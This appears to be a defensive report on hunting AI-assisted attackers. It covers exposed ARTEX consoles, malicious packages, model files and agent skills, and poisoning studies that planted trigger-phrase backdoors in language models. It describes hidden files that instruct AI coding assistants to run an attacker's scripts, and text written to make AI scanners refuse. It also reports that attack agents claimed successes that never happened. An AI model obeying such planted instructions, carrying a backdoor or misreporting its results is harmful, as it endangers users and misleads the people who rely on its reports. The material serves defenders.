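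ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so a victim has no copy to find, but defenders can easily recognise it from outside. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) explains that every build has the same favicon, the small icon that a browser shows on a tab. A scanner can hash the icon and list every server whose icon has the same hash. The English translation and renamed copies such as ScopeWeaver kept the icon, so the search finds them too.

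Censys published a count of 1,465 hosts on 5 November (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). The Hacker News reports a much larger number from the security company Intezer, which used scan data from another company, Validin. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, searched for AI hacking tools more generally and found more than 4,000 exposed instances (Abdullahi, 2026, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*).

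| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Hosts with an exposed ARTEX console | Early November | 1,465 |
| Intezer | Every address that showed an ARTEX console | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Shadowserver | Exposed AI hacking tools | Late November | about 4,200 |

Censys and Intezer differ mainly because Censys counted the consoles exposed at about the same time, while Intezer counted every console seen in nearly six months. The typical console did not last long. Half were reachable for eight days or less, although 1,458 stayed up for at least 30 days. Intezer first saw 7,596 of its consoles in the 47 days after the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub, and if each had stayed up for exactly eight days, only about 1,300 would have been online at once:

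7,596 consoles ÷ 47 days ≈ 162 new consoles a day

162 a day × 8 days ≈ 1,300 consoles

That is close to Censys' figure, though partly by luck, because long-lived consoles accumulate. Intezer saw about 4,200 consoles in the last week of its data. That count includes consoles that were online for only part of the week, and it came nearly three weeks after Censys' report, with 900 to 1,300 new consoles appearing each week. The companies' scans may also have covered different ports. About a quarter of Intezer's consoles were not on ARTEX's default port, where a scanner would look first.

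The number of addresses can also differ from the number of operators. Intezer counted a console again if it moved to a new address. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 650 of Censys' hosts sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting. Each block may belong to a single customer, or to a hosting company that sells servers with ARTEX already installed. Censys set these hosts aside, which left about 815 deployments that looked distinct.

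Shadowserver's total matches Intezer's for the final week, but the match does not confirm either figure, because Shadowserver's covers AI hacking tools in general.

Removing ARTEX may have attracted new users, but so could CrowdStrike's report on the tool, published the day before, or the English translation that appeared on the day of the removal. Intezer's figures therefore don't establish that the removal made ARTEX spread.

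### Whose consoles are they?

An exposed ARTEX console does not prove criminal use, because ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool. The Hacker News notes that many of the consoles in Intezer's count belong to researchers and red teams. Others may belong to students who installed ARTEX after reading about it in the news.

Of Censys' 1,465 hosts, 155 (10.6 per cent) also ran something else that Censys classes as a threat, which is the best published clue to the share used by criminals. Some ran command-and-control software such as Vshell or Cobalt Strike, and 70 ran CyberStrikeAI. But penetration testers use Cobalt Strike too, and Censys' list of threats includes ScopeSentry, a program by ARTEX's developer for finding an organisation's computers and their weaknesses. The 155 would therefore include honest testers who had installed both ARTEX and ScopeSentry, and would miss criminals who kept each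 tool on a separate server, so the true share could be well above or below a tenth.

A console's language doesn't show who operates it. Among consoles with a readable title, 80 per cent were in Chinese and 19 per cent in English, but the language depends on which version the operator downloaded, and anyone can install the Chinese one.

To tell whether a console belongs to a criminal, a hunter needs evidence of what its operator has done, such as traffic to a victim or the operator's own files.

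### What careless operators left open

An open directory is a folder whose contents a web server lists for any visitor. Attackers create them when they use a simple web server to move tools between machines and share more files than they meant to. Censys found 32 open directories on hosts running ARTEX. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, one exposed the operator's entire home directory, including a history of typed commands. Others held exploit code, malware and tools for moving between Windows computers.

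CrowdStrike found the South Korean campaign partly through such directories. They contained the attacker's prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings, which showed that the attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model and also ran Claude Code and Grok. Investigators could therefore read some of the material a model provider would see, without asking the provider for it.

Censys later reported that the directories had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published. The campaign began in late September, so a hunter who found the directories on the first day might have had about six weeks to act. One person could have examined every new ARTEX console in August, when fewer than ten a week were appearing. But nobody had publicly connected ARTEX with a crime by then, and it is unclear whether the files already pointed to the banks, although some file names suggested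 an interest in payment and gaming services.

In another case, threat hunters found an attack within days, while it was still under way. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes three open directories that the company captured on one staging server between 9 and 13 July. Hunt.io found an AI agent mapping the ministry's network by itself. The attacker had also staged an implant, a program that lets an intruder keep control of a compromised machine. On 15 July, Hunt.io warned Thailand's national cybersecurity bodies, which acknowledged the warning the same day. The warning may have come in time to limit the damage, but the agent was already inside the ministry's network.

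The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attack server that researchers found even later, when most of the preparation was over. An attacker, assisted by Claude Code and another AI agent, had used the server to scan millions of targets for a known vulnerability. Its logs recorded more than 900 successful exploits. The discovery was useful because those victims could still be warned before the attacker had used everything taken from them.

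Investigators should check AI agents' records before relying on them. Check Point researchers who examined ARTEX control panels found that the agents ran large attacks for a few hundred dollars with little human help, but also failed and sometimes reported successes that had not happened. Before warning the organisations that an agent lists as victims, an investigator should look for stolen data or matching traffic, because the attacker may never have got into some of them.

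Open directories also give a biased picture of attackers, because the careful ones don't leave their files exposed. A researcher who finds an attacker's login page can't simply try passwords, since breaking into a criminal's server is a crime in many countries.

### What was visible before the attack on an internet provider

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), published on 1 December, is Microsoft's account of a recent intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. It allows a closer comparison between what scanners can see and what a victim needs to know.

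The attacker got in through a web application on one of the provider's servers. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, the attacker was reading subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes of that command, the attacker had placed web shells (small programs for running commands through a website) on three more servers.

The compromised servers communicated with an outside address serving a CyberStrikeAI console. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), Microsoft says that this traffic links the operation to a console the attacker controlled, but that it does not show which steps the AI performed.

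The internet provider might have been able to identify the server before the attack, because Team Cymru had published a way to recognise CyberStrikeAI months earlier. If this console was already online and used the standard banner, a scanner could have added its address to a list. The provider could then have blocked the address or raised an alarm as soon as one of its own servers contacted the console. The server also had a domain name, so there should have been a registration record.

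Microsoft does not establish whether the console was online in time for early detection. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that its timings exclude "any preparation before the first event". The attacker might have set up the server months ahead or on the same morning. A hunter with stored scans could check when the console first appeared, and that date would be a better guide to the chance of early detection than the 13 minutes.

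Even if a hunter had found the console long before the attack, they could not have told from it that the target was an internet provider. The provider would have had to act on a list of suspicious servers, some of which belonged to honest testers. Including those testers matters less when the provider is only blocking outgoing connections, because few subscriber databases have any reason to contact a stranger's penetration-testing console. The block would have to cover the whole network, because when direct outgoing connections failed, the operation relayed its traffic through another server that could still connect out.

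The operator later replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same infrastructure with a modified ARTEX, renamed Hounded. A search for CyberStrikeAI alone would then have missed the server, but a hunter watching its address would have seen the change. The replacement may have had little to do with detection, since ThreatBook, a security company that acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September, discontinued the open-source version in November because of abuse. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies remain available.

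Microsoft also saw seven similar intrusions, at organisations including a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. In all seven, tasks were named and commands were written in a similar way. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft could not tie the intrusions to one console, operator or campaign. Like the style of machine-written code, these habits are better evidence of what kind of tool was used than of who used it.

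### Grouping domains that look unrelated

Hunters also want to know which servers and domains belong to the same operation. The roughly 70 fake news sites in the French advertising agency's network, which Anthropic calls GTG-54002, posed as separate publications, but they shared a host and were registered in the same ten-week burst. Dozens of independent newspapers would be unlikely to start in the same ten weeks and choose the same host.

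The dates alone would not have found them. Suppose that people registered ten million domains worldwide in those weeks, and that one in 10,000 used the same hosting. (These numbers are invented.) The hunter would have 1,000 domains to examine, of which 70 belonged to the network:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 domains

70 ÷ 1,000 = 7 per cent

If one in 20 of the other 930 domains was also a news site, keeping only news sites would leave about 47 innocent domains along with the 70. The hunter would then have to compare the articles. The agency had Claude rewrite them, so the wording might differ from site to site while the choice of stories and the order of the facts stayed the same.

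A genuine publisher that launches 70 local news sites may well also register them together and put them on one host. Some hosts sell a domain and web space as a package, so a special offer could lead many unrelated customers to register domains in the same week. The hunter needs to check whether the sites hide their common ownership and whether their supposed journalists exist.

The pattern also takes time to form. The agency registered about seven domains a week on average, so after two weeks it would have had only about 14, too few to stand out. A hunter who already knew one of the sites could have found the first related ones by then, but someone searching for unusual bursts of registrations would probably have noticed the pattern only near the end.

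Some connections are stronger evidence than a shared host. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, another Hunt.io investigation, describes five open directories that belonged to one campaign against targets in Asia. The Hunt.io researchers connected them through a proxy address that appeared in 120 matches across the files. The directories also shared accounts, and one linked directly to malware in another. Unrelated attackers might rent from the same host, but they would have little reason to use each other's accounts. AI agents that register domains and configure servers, like those of GTG-20006, may create more such connections by repeating the same settings each time.

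### Where hunting fails

Short-lived servers leave defenders little time to act. If a console stays online for eight days and a hunter searches once a week, the console will be three and a half days old on average when the hunter finds it, even if the scanner recorded it immediately. That leaves four and a half days to examine it and warn anyone, while searching daily leaves about seven and a half. The useful period can be far shorter once defenders start blocking addresses. The Hacker News reports that ReversingLabs found ARTEX agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes.

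Many attackers also send their traffic through other people's equipment. Telekom Security (2026) examined a customer's Zyxel network gateway that attackers had turned into a proxy, even though it was running the newest firmware available for that model. Its address would have led a hunter to the customer, who was a victim. The device also carried at least two separate sets of malicious activity, so grouping attacks by address could have merged two operations into one. All the malicious files were in temporary folders, so restarting the device would have erased evidence the investigators needed.

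Large cloud services cause similar confusion. Thousands of websites may share one address at a company that delivers web pages for its customers, and blocking that address would cut off all of them. A cloud host may also give an attacker's address to a new customer soon after the attacker leaves. A hunter therefore has to record when an address was malicious and recheck it before reporting the current user.

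Fingerprints fail when an operator changes whatever the scanner looks for. A search for ARTEX's icon alone would miss a server whose operator had replaced it. Many operators change nothing, and some change too little. Censys' *AdaptixC2* (2026) found 217 hosts in June running the attack framework AdaptixC2 with default or nearly default settings. Some operators had changed a label that the server sends with each reply but kept the standard error page, so Censys searches for both. A search for several features is harder to evade than a search for one, provided it accepts servers that match only some of them.

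The simplest way to avoid scanners is to keep the console off the public internet. ARTEX does not need a publicly reachable console, and Censys says the total number of copies is probably higher than its count. Scans can't show how much higher, and the operators who hide their consoles are probably more careful than the rest.

The Hacker News recommends looking for behaviour that stays the same when attackers change servers or rename their tools, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart. Defenders can use this to catch an attacker whose console no scanner has found, but only after the sign-in attempts have begun.

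## Checking public models, datasets, packages and agent skills for planted attacks

Attackers can deliver a payload without their own server by publishing it on a public registry of AI models, datasets, software packages or agent skills. These registries host files for free, and most let anyone publish. The attacker uploads a file once, and victims download it themselves. The download looks to a victim's firewall like any other that the company's programmers make from the same trusted site.

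When an attacker publishes a payload, anyone can download the file and examine it before using it, which is rarely possible with malware on a private server. The time defenders have to examine it depends mainly on whether the attacker publishes something new or takes over something people already use.

### How quickly a payload spreads

Most software relies on other people's packages, which rely on further packages, and installation tools fetch all of them automatically. In March 2026, North Korean hackers took over the account of the person who maintains axios, a popular JavaScript package, and published versions that installed a backdoor. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), in *Batten Down Your Packages*, report that the malicious versions were gone from npm, the main JavaScript registry, within three hours. But people and programs download axios more than 100 million times a week:

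100,000,000 ÷ 168 hours × 3 hours ≈ 1.8 million downloads

There were far fewer victims than downloads, because many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions and automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Google still helped affected customers in at least 13 countries.

A new malicious package may sit in the registry for weeks before anyone installs it. A hijacked package already has users, so it starts reaching victims within minutes, and the best chance to stop the attack comes earlier, when the attacker steals the publisher's credentials. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) describes a June attack on 32 of Red Hat's packages that used credentials that had been dormant for 49 days. If the attacker held them all that time, replacing them at any point before the attack would have made them useless.

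The number of malicious open-source packages identified rose by 1,444 per cent, or more than fifteenfold, from 2024 to 2025, according to Open Source Security Foundation figures cited by Vanderlee and Carrera. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, and a single attacker can upload thousands of malicious packages, so a typical programmer was not necessarily fifteen times as likely to install one.

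### What an attacker can plant

The payload may be code or text, and it may take effect long after the download.

| Payload | When it takes effect | What a defender can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside a model file | When someone loads the model | The commands in the file, without loading it |
| Poisoned training data | After someone trains a model on it, often only when a trigger appears | Where the data came from, its content and the trained model's behaviour |
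| A trojanised package or agent skill | On installation or first use | The code, and how it differs from the previous version |
| Text written as instructions for an AI system | When an AI system reads it | Everything the system will read, including hidden folders |

Attackers can hide code in a model file because many models come in Python's pickle format. A pickle file can contain commands as well as numbers, and Python runs the commands while loading the file. The model may still work perfectly, so testing its answers won't reveal the attack. In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two such models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own scanner had not marked either as unsafe.

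Poisoned training data consists of examples that teach a model something its developer doesn't want, such as misbehaving whenever a particular phrase appears, so there is no malicious code to find. The dataset's publishers may not know that some of their examples are poisoned.

A trojanised package or skill works as described but also does something harmful. The harmful part is sometimes outside the package. VirusTotal (2026), Google's service for checking suspicious files, warned that many agent skills include "setup" steps in which users paste in a command or run a downloaded program. Users are accustomed to such steps, so an attacker can publish a nearly harmless skill and deliver the malware from somewhere else.

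Ordinary malware scanners look for harmful code, so they can easily miss text aimed at AI systems. The security company Socket found a campaign of at least 19 npm packages that planted instructions for AI coding assistants on programmers' computers. These packages also stole API keys and tried to spread to other machines, so a scanner that ignored the text might still have caught the code. If a malicious skill contained only text, the scanner would have no code to detect.

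### Names that people and models get wrong

Socket's 19 packages relied on typosquatting, which means giving a package a name that people may type by accident or mistake for a popular package's name. Attackers can also copy the names of companies' internal packages, which outsiders aren't supposed to know. Microsoft (2026) found 33 malicious npm packages named this way. If a company's installation tool is badly configured, it may install the attacker's package from the public registry instead of the company's own package, an attack called dependency confusion.

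Attackers can also take package names from language models, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist when programmers ask for code. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for the model to recommend it again. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models across 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-source models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43 per cent of those names appeared in all ten attempts.

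Those models are now old and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes are useful to attackers because they recur. The repetition also helps defenders, because a registry can put the same questions to popular models, collect the invented names and reserve them before anyone else does. An AI agent that looks up each package before installing it will notice that an invented name doesn't exist, but only until an attacker registers it.

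An agent can also choose a real package that is malicious. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a case where North Korean attackers uploaded cryptocurrency-themed packages, and an AI coding agent helped add one to a legitimate trading project. The package's name may not have looked suspicious, so checking for misspellings would not have helped.

### How much poisoned data is enough

The idea of poisoning a public dataset became much more practical in 2023. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied datasets such as LAION-400M, which lists links to about 400 million images with their captions. Anyone who uses the dataset has to download the images from the original websites. Some of those websites' domains had expired, so an attacker could buy them and serve different images. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of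 0.01 per cent of the dataset:

400,000,000 × 0.01 per cent = 40,000 images

They showed that the attack was possible but did not carry it out. A dataset's publisher can prevent it by listing a hash for each image, so that users can reject any that have changed, but this check also rejects images that a website has only resized. Expired domains create a similar risk for software registries. Vanderlee and Carrera warn that an attacker who buys the domain of a maintainer's old email address can receive the password-reset message and take over the package.

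*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, gives evidence that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must poison a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data.

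Each poisoned document began with some ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever it met the phrase and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 20 tokens for each of its parameters:

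13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The experiments do not establish that 250 web pages could make a large commercial model sabotage code, or that the backdoor would survive the model's later safety training. The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, whereas an attacker could easily write 250 pages but would have to hope that a developer collected them and didn't filter them out. The largest model was also small by commercial standards, and the backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger. More worryingly, in smaller experiments the researchers trained existing models further on poisoned examples, which taught them to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

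Reading a sample of the data is almost useless against poisoning on this scale. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training data contained about 260 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one poisoned document:

10,000 × 250 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.0096

An automatic filter can scan a whole dataset and would probably remove pages of gibberish, but it would have more trouble with sensible-looking text that an attacker wrote to plant a backdoor. Testing the finished model is also unreliable because the tester has to guess the backdoor's trigger. Knowing where the data came from therefore matters more than it does for a package, whose code an analyst can at least read in full.

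### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can run programs and read files on its user's computer. Its users share skills through a public marketplace, ClawHub. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills there on 1 February 2026 and found that 341 (about 12 per cent) were malicious. Koi linked 335 of the 341 to one campaign.

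Outside that campaign, Koi found only six malicious skills, or about 0.2 per cent of the rest. One attacker therefore seems to have uploaded most of the malicious skills in the marketplace. Six may be an undercount, because an analyst who recognised the campaign's repeated pattern could find most of its skills quickly, but would have had less help in finding an attacker who had uploaded just one.

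TechInformed reports that in a different audit of ClawHub, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283, or 7 per cent, with critical flaws that exposed credentials. These flaws mostly come from careless programming rather than planted attacks, so adding Snyk's 7 per cent to Koi's 12 per cent would give a meaningless total.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill published on ClawHub. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* explains that the system computes the skill's hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If the hash is new, an AI model reads the whole skill, including its instructions and any scripts they refer to. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the marketplace then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it.

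An attacker can defeat the hash lookup by changing one character, but the AI review can catch much more. It would have had a good chance of catching the freight group's invented customs skill, because a form-filling skill has little reason to download and run a program. But many legitimate skills also ask users to install something, and if all of them carry warnings, users will learn to ignore the warnings. The review also can't examine a program that the attacker hasn't yet uploaded to the download address. OpenClaw describes the scanning as "one layer" of its defences.

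### How a security scanner led attackers to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 AI services. Computers that run it often hold API keys for several model providers, which makes it a valuable target. In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP, which Google also calls UNC6780, compromised the package.

TeamPCP had previously compromised Trivy, a free tool that checks software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes their software. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy, so it installed a malicious one. That version stole the credentials that the attackers later used to publish LiteLLM releases.

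On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. They searched the computers that installed them for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what they found to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. Three days later, according to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Both packages were the real projects, so checking the spelling of the name did not protect users.

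PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts the package's downloads at over 95 million a month, which gives a rough upper limit on how many people and programs fetched a malicious version:

95,000,000 ÷ 43,200 minutes × 40 minutes ≈ 88,000 downloads

FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, found it hard to warn other users. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion of the attack, and how somebody using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the owner's account as well. During an attack like this, users shouldn't rely on the project's own page to judge whether a release is safe.

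The attackers uploaded the malicious releases straight to PyPI, so the packages contained code that was missing from LiteLLM's public source. Anyone who compared the two could have spotted the extra code without recognising it as malware. LiteLLM later used the same comparison to check its earlier releases. The comparison is harder when a package's published files differ from the source for innocent reasons, for example because a tool has compressed the code.

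LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its developers had pinned its packages, so the image installs only the exact versions they named. They had not pinned Trivy in their own pipeline. Datadog advises anyone who installed a malicious version to assume that the attackers have every credential on the machine, and deleting the package doesn't make those credentials safe again.

### Genuine attestations on malicious packages

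Akamai reports that after Telnyx was compromised, it replaced its long-lived publishing credentials with PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives the build pipeline a temporary token for each release. This is safer because a thief can't store the token and use it weeks later. But malware running inside the pipeline can steal the token during the release, and TeamPCP had already begun using malware that did so.

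The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes Google as saying that TeamPCP has used this malware, DUSTMAKER, since April. DUSTMAKER replaced SANDCLOCK, the group's earlier credential stealer, and added ways of attacking AI tools. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* says the malware hides files in folders that AI coding assistants read automatically. These files contain settings that tell the assistant to run the attacker's scripts. A programmer who reviews only the project's visible code could miss these files.

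DUSTMAKER also puts text about extreme security breaches at the top of some of its files, to make AI scanners refuse to analyse the code below. This works if the scanning system records a refusal as "nothing found". Defenders can instead treat a refusal as a reason for a person to check the package.

TeamPCP used the stolen tokens to publish malicious packages with valid build attestations, which are signed statements of the source code and build system that produced a package. Both the signatures and the information about where the packages came from were genuine. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* reports that these packages could pass the automated trust checks of AI coding agents.

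An attack on the TanStack packages in May shows how malicious packages can carry accurate attestations. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains a widely used standard for build attestations, divides the attack into three stages. First, a badly configured pipeline ran code that an outsider had submitted. That code then altered a store of files that the project's release process later reused. When the release process loaded those files, the attacker's code took its temporary token and published 84 malicious package files under TanStack's identity. Their attestations correctly named TanStack's source code and its usual release process.

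The attestations were accurate because the attacker had taken control of TanStack's build environment. An attestation shows where a package was built, so someone still has to examine the source code and what happened during the build to learn whether the package is safe.

The levels of SLSA's standard differ in how much they protect the build. News reports often said that the TanStack packages had reached Build Level 3, and Channel Insider and Techzine say the same of DUSTMAKER's packages. SLSA disputes this for TanStack, saying that npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the system to stop one build from tampering with another and to prevent builds from accessing signing secrets. A system that did this would have blocked the TanStack attack, but it would still build and sign malicious source code.

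Attestations remain useful against other attacks. Someone who publishes a lookalike package can't produce an attestation from the real project's build system. If LiteLLM had attested its releases, and its users' tools had required an attestation, the direct uploads to PyPI would have failed the check. But attackers keep finding ways into the build system. The malicious Red Hat packages in June had valid attestations, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another such package in September.

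SLSA says a simpler check would have detected the TanStack attack within minutes. Both release runs that published malicious packages failed because the project's own tests had found a problem. A failed run should not publish anything, so SLSA suggests raising an alarm when one does. The project's maintainers are best placed to do this because standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run succeeded.

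### Checking a file before using it

A company can't investigate every package as thoroughly as a security firm would, but it can combine several low-effort checks that fail in different ways.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source and publisher history | Lookalikes, invented names, unknown publishers, code missing from the public source | Hijacked accounts and pipelines; faked histories |
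| Pinned version and hash | Unexpected updates; files that someone changed after approval | Malware in the approved version |
| Safe file format | Commands inside a model file | Poisoned behaviour; harmful scripts supplied with the model |
| Static scan (reading the file without running it) | Known malware and suspicious commands | New disguises; programs that arrive later |
| Isolated run | Unexpected connections; attempts to read credentials | Malware that waits or recognises the test |
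| Waiting period | Malware that others find quickly | Malware that nobody has found |

The history check starts with the exact name, the publisher and the dates of earlier releases. Attackers can fake some of this. Daily Security Review's *IronWorm Rust Malware Hits 36 npm Packages in Supply Chain Attack* describes attackers who backdated changes to their code by up to 13 years to make it look long established. The registry's upload dates are harder to fake, because the publisher doesn't set them. In the freight case, even the true history would have looked safe, because the group had hijacked the account of a developer with a good record.

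Once someone has approved a file, the company should pin its version and record its hash, and do the same for every package it relies on. The hash matters because some registries let a publisher add or replace files under an existing version number. PyPI made this harder in July 2026, when it began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. Pinning also blocks helpful updates, so when a security fix comes out, someone has to repeat the checks and pin the new version.

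For models, the safest choice is a format that can't contain commands, such as safetensors, which stores only a model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Many models aren't available in it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, which can contain commands. The paper's tool loads a pickle file only if its commands are ones that the model's software should need. In tests, it rejected every malicious model but also refused 20.2 per cent of the harmless ones, which users would have to load another way.

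Scanners are more convenient, but a determined attacker can often get past them. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) identified 133 ways of disguising harmful commands in pickle files, and the best scanner they tested missed 89 per cent of them. Because they were looking for disguises that would work, this figure shows what a skilled attacker could do but is little guide to the share of malicious files in circulation that scanners miss. Kellas and colleagues found that scanners also missed some models already known to be malicious. A file that passes a scan therefore still needs the next check, though a warning is a good reason to stop.

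An isolated run uses a disposable computer with no real credentials on it, where an analyst can watch what the file does. The analyst can leave a honeytoken there to see whether the program steals it. After installing a package, the analyst should also import it and use its main functions, because malicious code may not run during installation. Attackers often hid code in installation scripts, which npm has blocked by default since July 2026, but the second wave of the Red Hat campaign had evaded tools that monitor installation even before that change. In July, Microsoft (2026) found malicious AsyncAPI packages that delivered their payload when a program imported them. To test a skill, the analyst should have an agent carry out the skill's task, such as filling in a customs form with invented details.

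The easiest check is to wait before installing a new release. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend waiting at least 24 hours, which would have avoided both the axios and LiteLLM attacks. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically, has waited three days by default since July. Waiting also delays security fixes. A company can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but it should first confirm the vulnerability through a source other than the release notes, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as urgent.

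The wait only helps if somebody discovers the malware during it. Security companies scan releases as they appear, but they don't find all the malware. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages from a campaign that began in August 2023 and came to light only in October 2026. The freight group's skill had been public for two weeks when the clerk's agent installed it, so a three-day wait would not have prevented the installation.

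## Spotting test runs against an AI system

Someone who writes a password-stealing program can usually tell whether it works by running it on their own computer. It is harder to predict whether an input will fool an AI model. An image that fools one classifier may not fool another, and a prompt that a language model refuses may succeed after a small change of wording. Attackers therefore test their attacks beforehand, so that they don't waste accounts or alert the target with failed attempts.

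The group that attacked the freight company could also have rehearsed. Before uploading its customs skill, it could have installed the skill on its own copy of the same AI agent and checked that the password program ran. The freight company would have seen none of this, but if the agent relied on a commercial model, the model's provider would have received the rehearsal's traffic along with all its other traffic.

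### Practice on a substitute model

An attacker who can't download the target model can practise on a substitute that behaves in much the same way. The attacker uses the substitute to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. This works because of transferability, which means that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another with the same task, even if the two learned from different data (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*).

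An attacker can practise offline on a downloaded public model, where the target's owner can't see the tests. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging* calls such preparation "difficult to mitigate". Many companies build their models on open ones, and MITRE notes that attackers who know the underlying design can make a more realistic substitute for the target. They may find that design in a research paper or on the company's blog.

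The attacker can also copy the target by sending it requests. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works. The attacker sends a batch of inputs, records the target's answers and trains a copy on them. The attacker then uses the copy to help choose the next batch, and repeats this until the money runs out or the attacker decides to stop. Some attackers want the copy because it gives similar answers without the fee, and others want to practise attacks on it. The target's owner can record all the requests used to make the copy, but not the practice attacks.

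According to *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), attacks on image classifiers succeed less often when the attacker prepares them on a substitute model than when the attacker tunes them on the target. The gap is greatest for large models and for attackers who want one particular wrong answer. Owners can widen it by training their model on adversarial examples made with other models. Many attackers therefore still have a reason to test the real system, where the owner can watch them.

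### Comparing each request with earlier ones

An attacker who tunes an input on the real system usually starts with one version, repeatedly makes small changes and keeps those that help. Each request may look harmless, but few honest customers send an image classifier thousands of nearly identical pictures. Li and colleagues found that consecutive pictures in an attack were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures.

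To detect this, the owner reduces each request to a compact representation, such as an embedding (a short list of numbers) or a set of hashes. Comparing complete images would take too long. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one large image with a million earlier ones. The detector then compares this representation with the stored ones and flags the request if too many of them are too close to it.

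Chen and colleagues used a simple distance rule. Their detector finds the *k* earlier requests nearest to the new one, averages their distances from it, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. Suppose that *k* is 3, the threshold is 1 and each representation has only two numbers. A new request is at (3, 4), and its nearest neighbours are at (3.3, 4), (3, 4.4) and (3.3, 4.4). The first two are 0.3 and 0.4 away, and the third is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 away:

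(0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.4

The average distance is below 1, so the detector raises an alarm. A request whose nearest neighbours are 2, 3 and 4 away has an average of 3 and passes. One with neighbours at 0, 3 and 4 has an average of about 2.3 and also passes, so a customer who accidentally sends the same picture twice won't set off the alarm.

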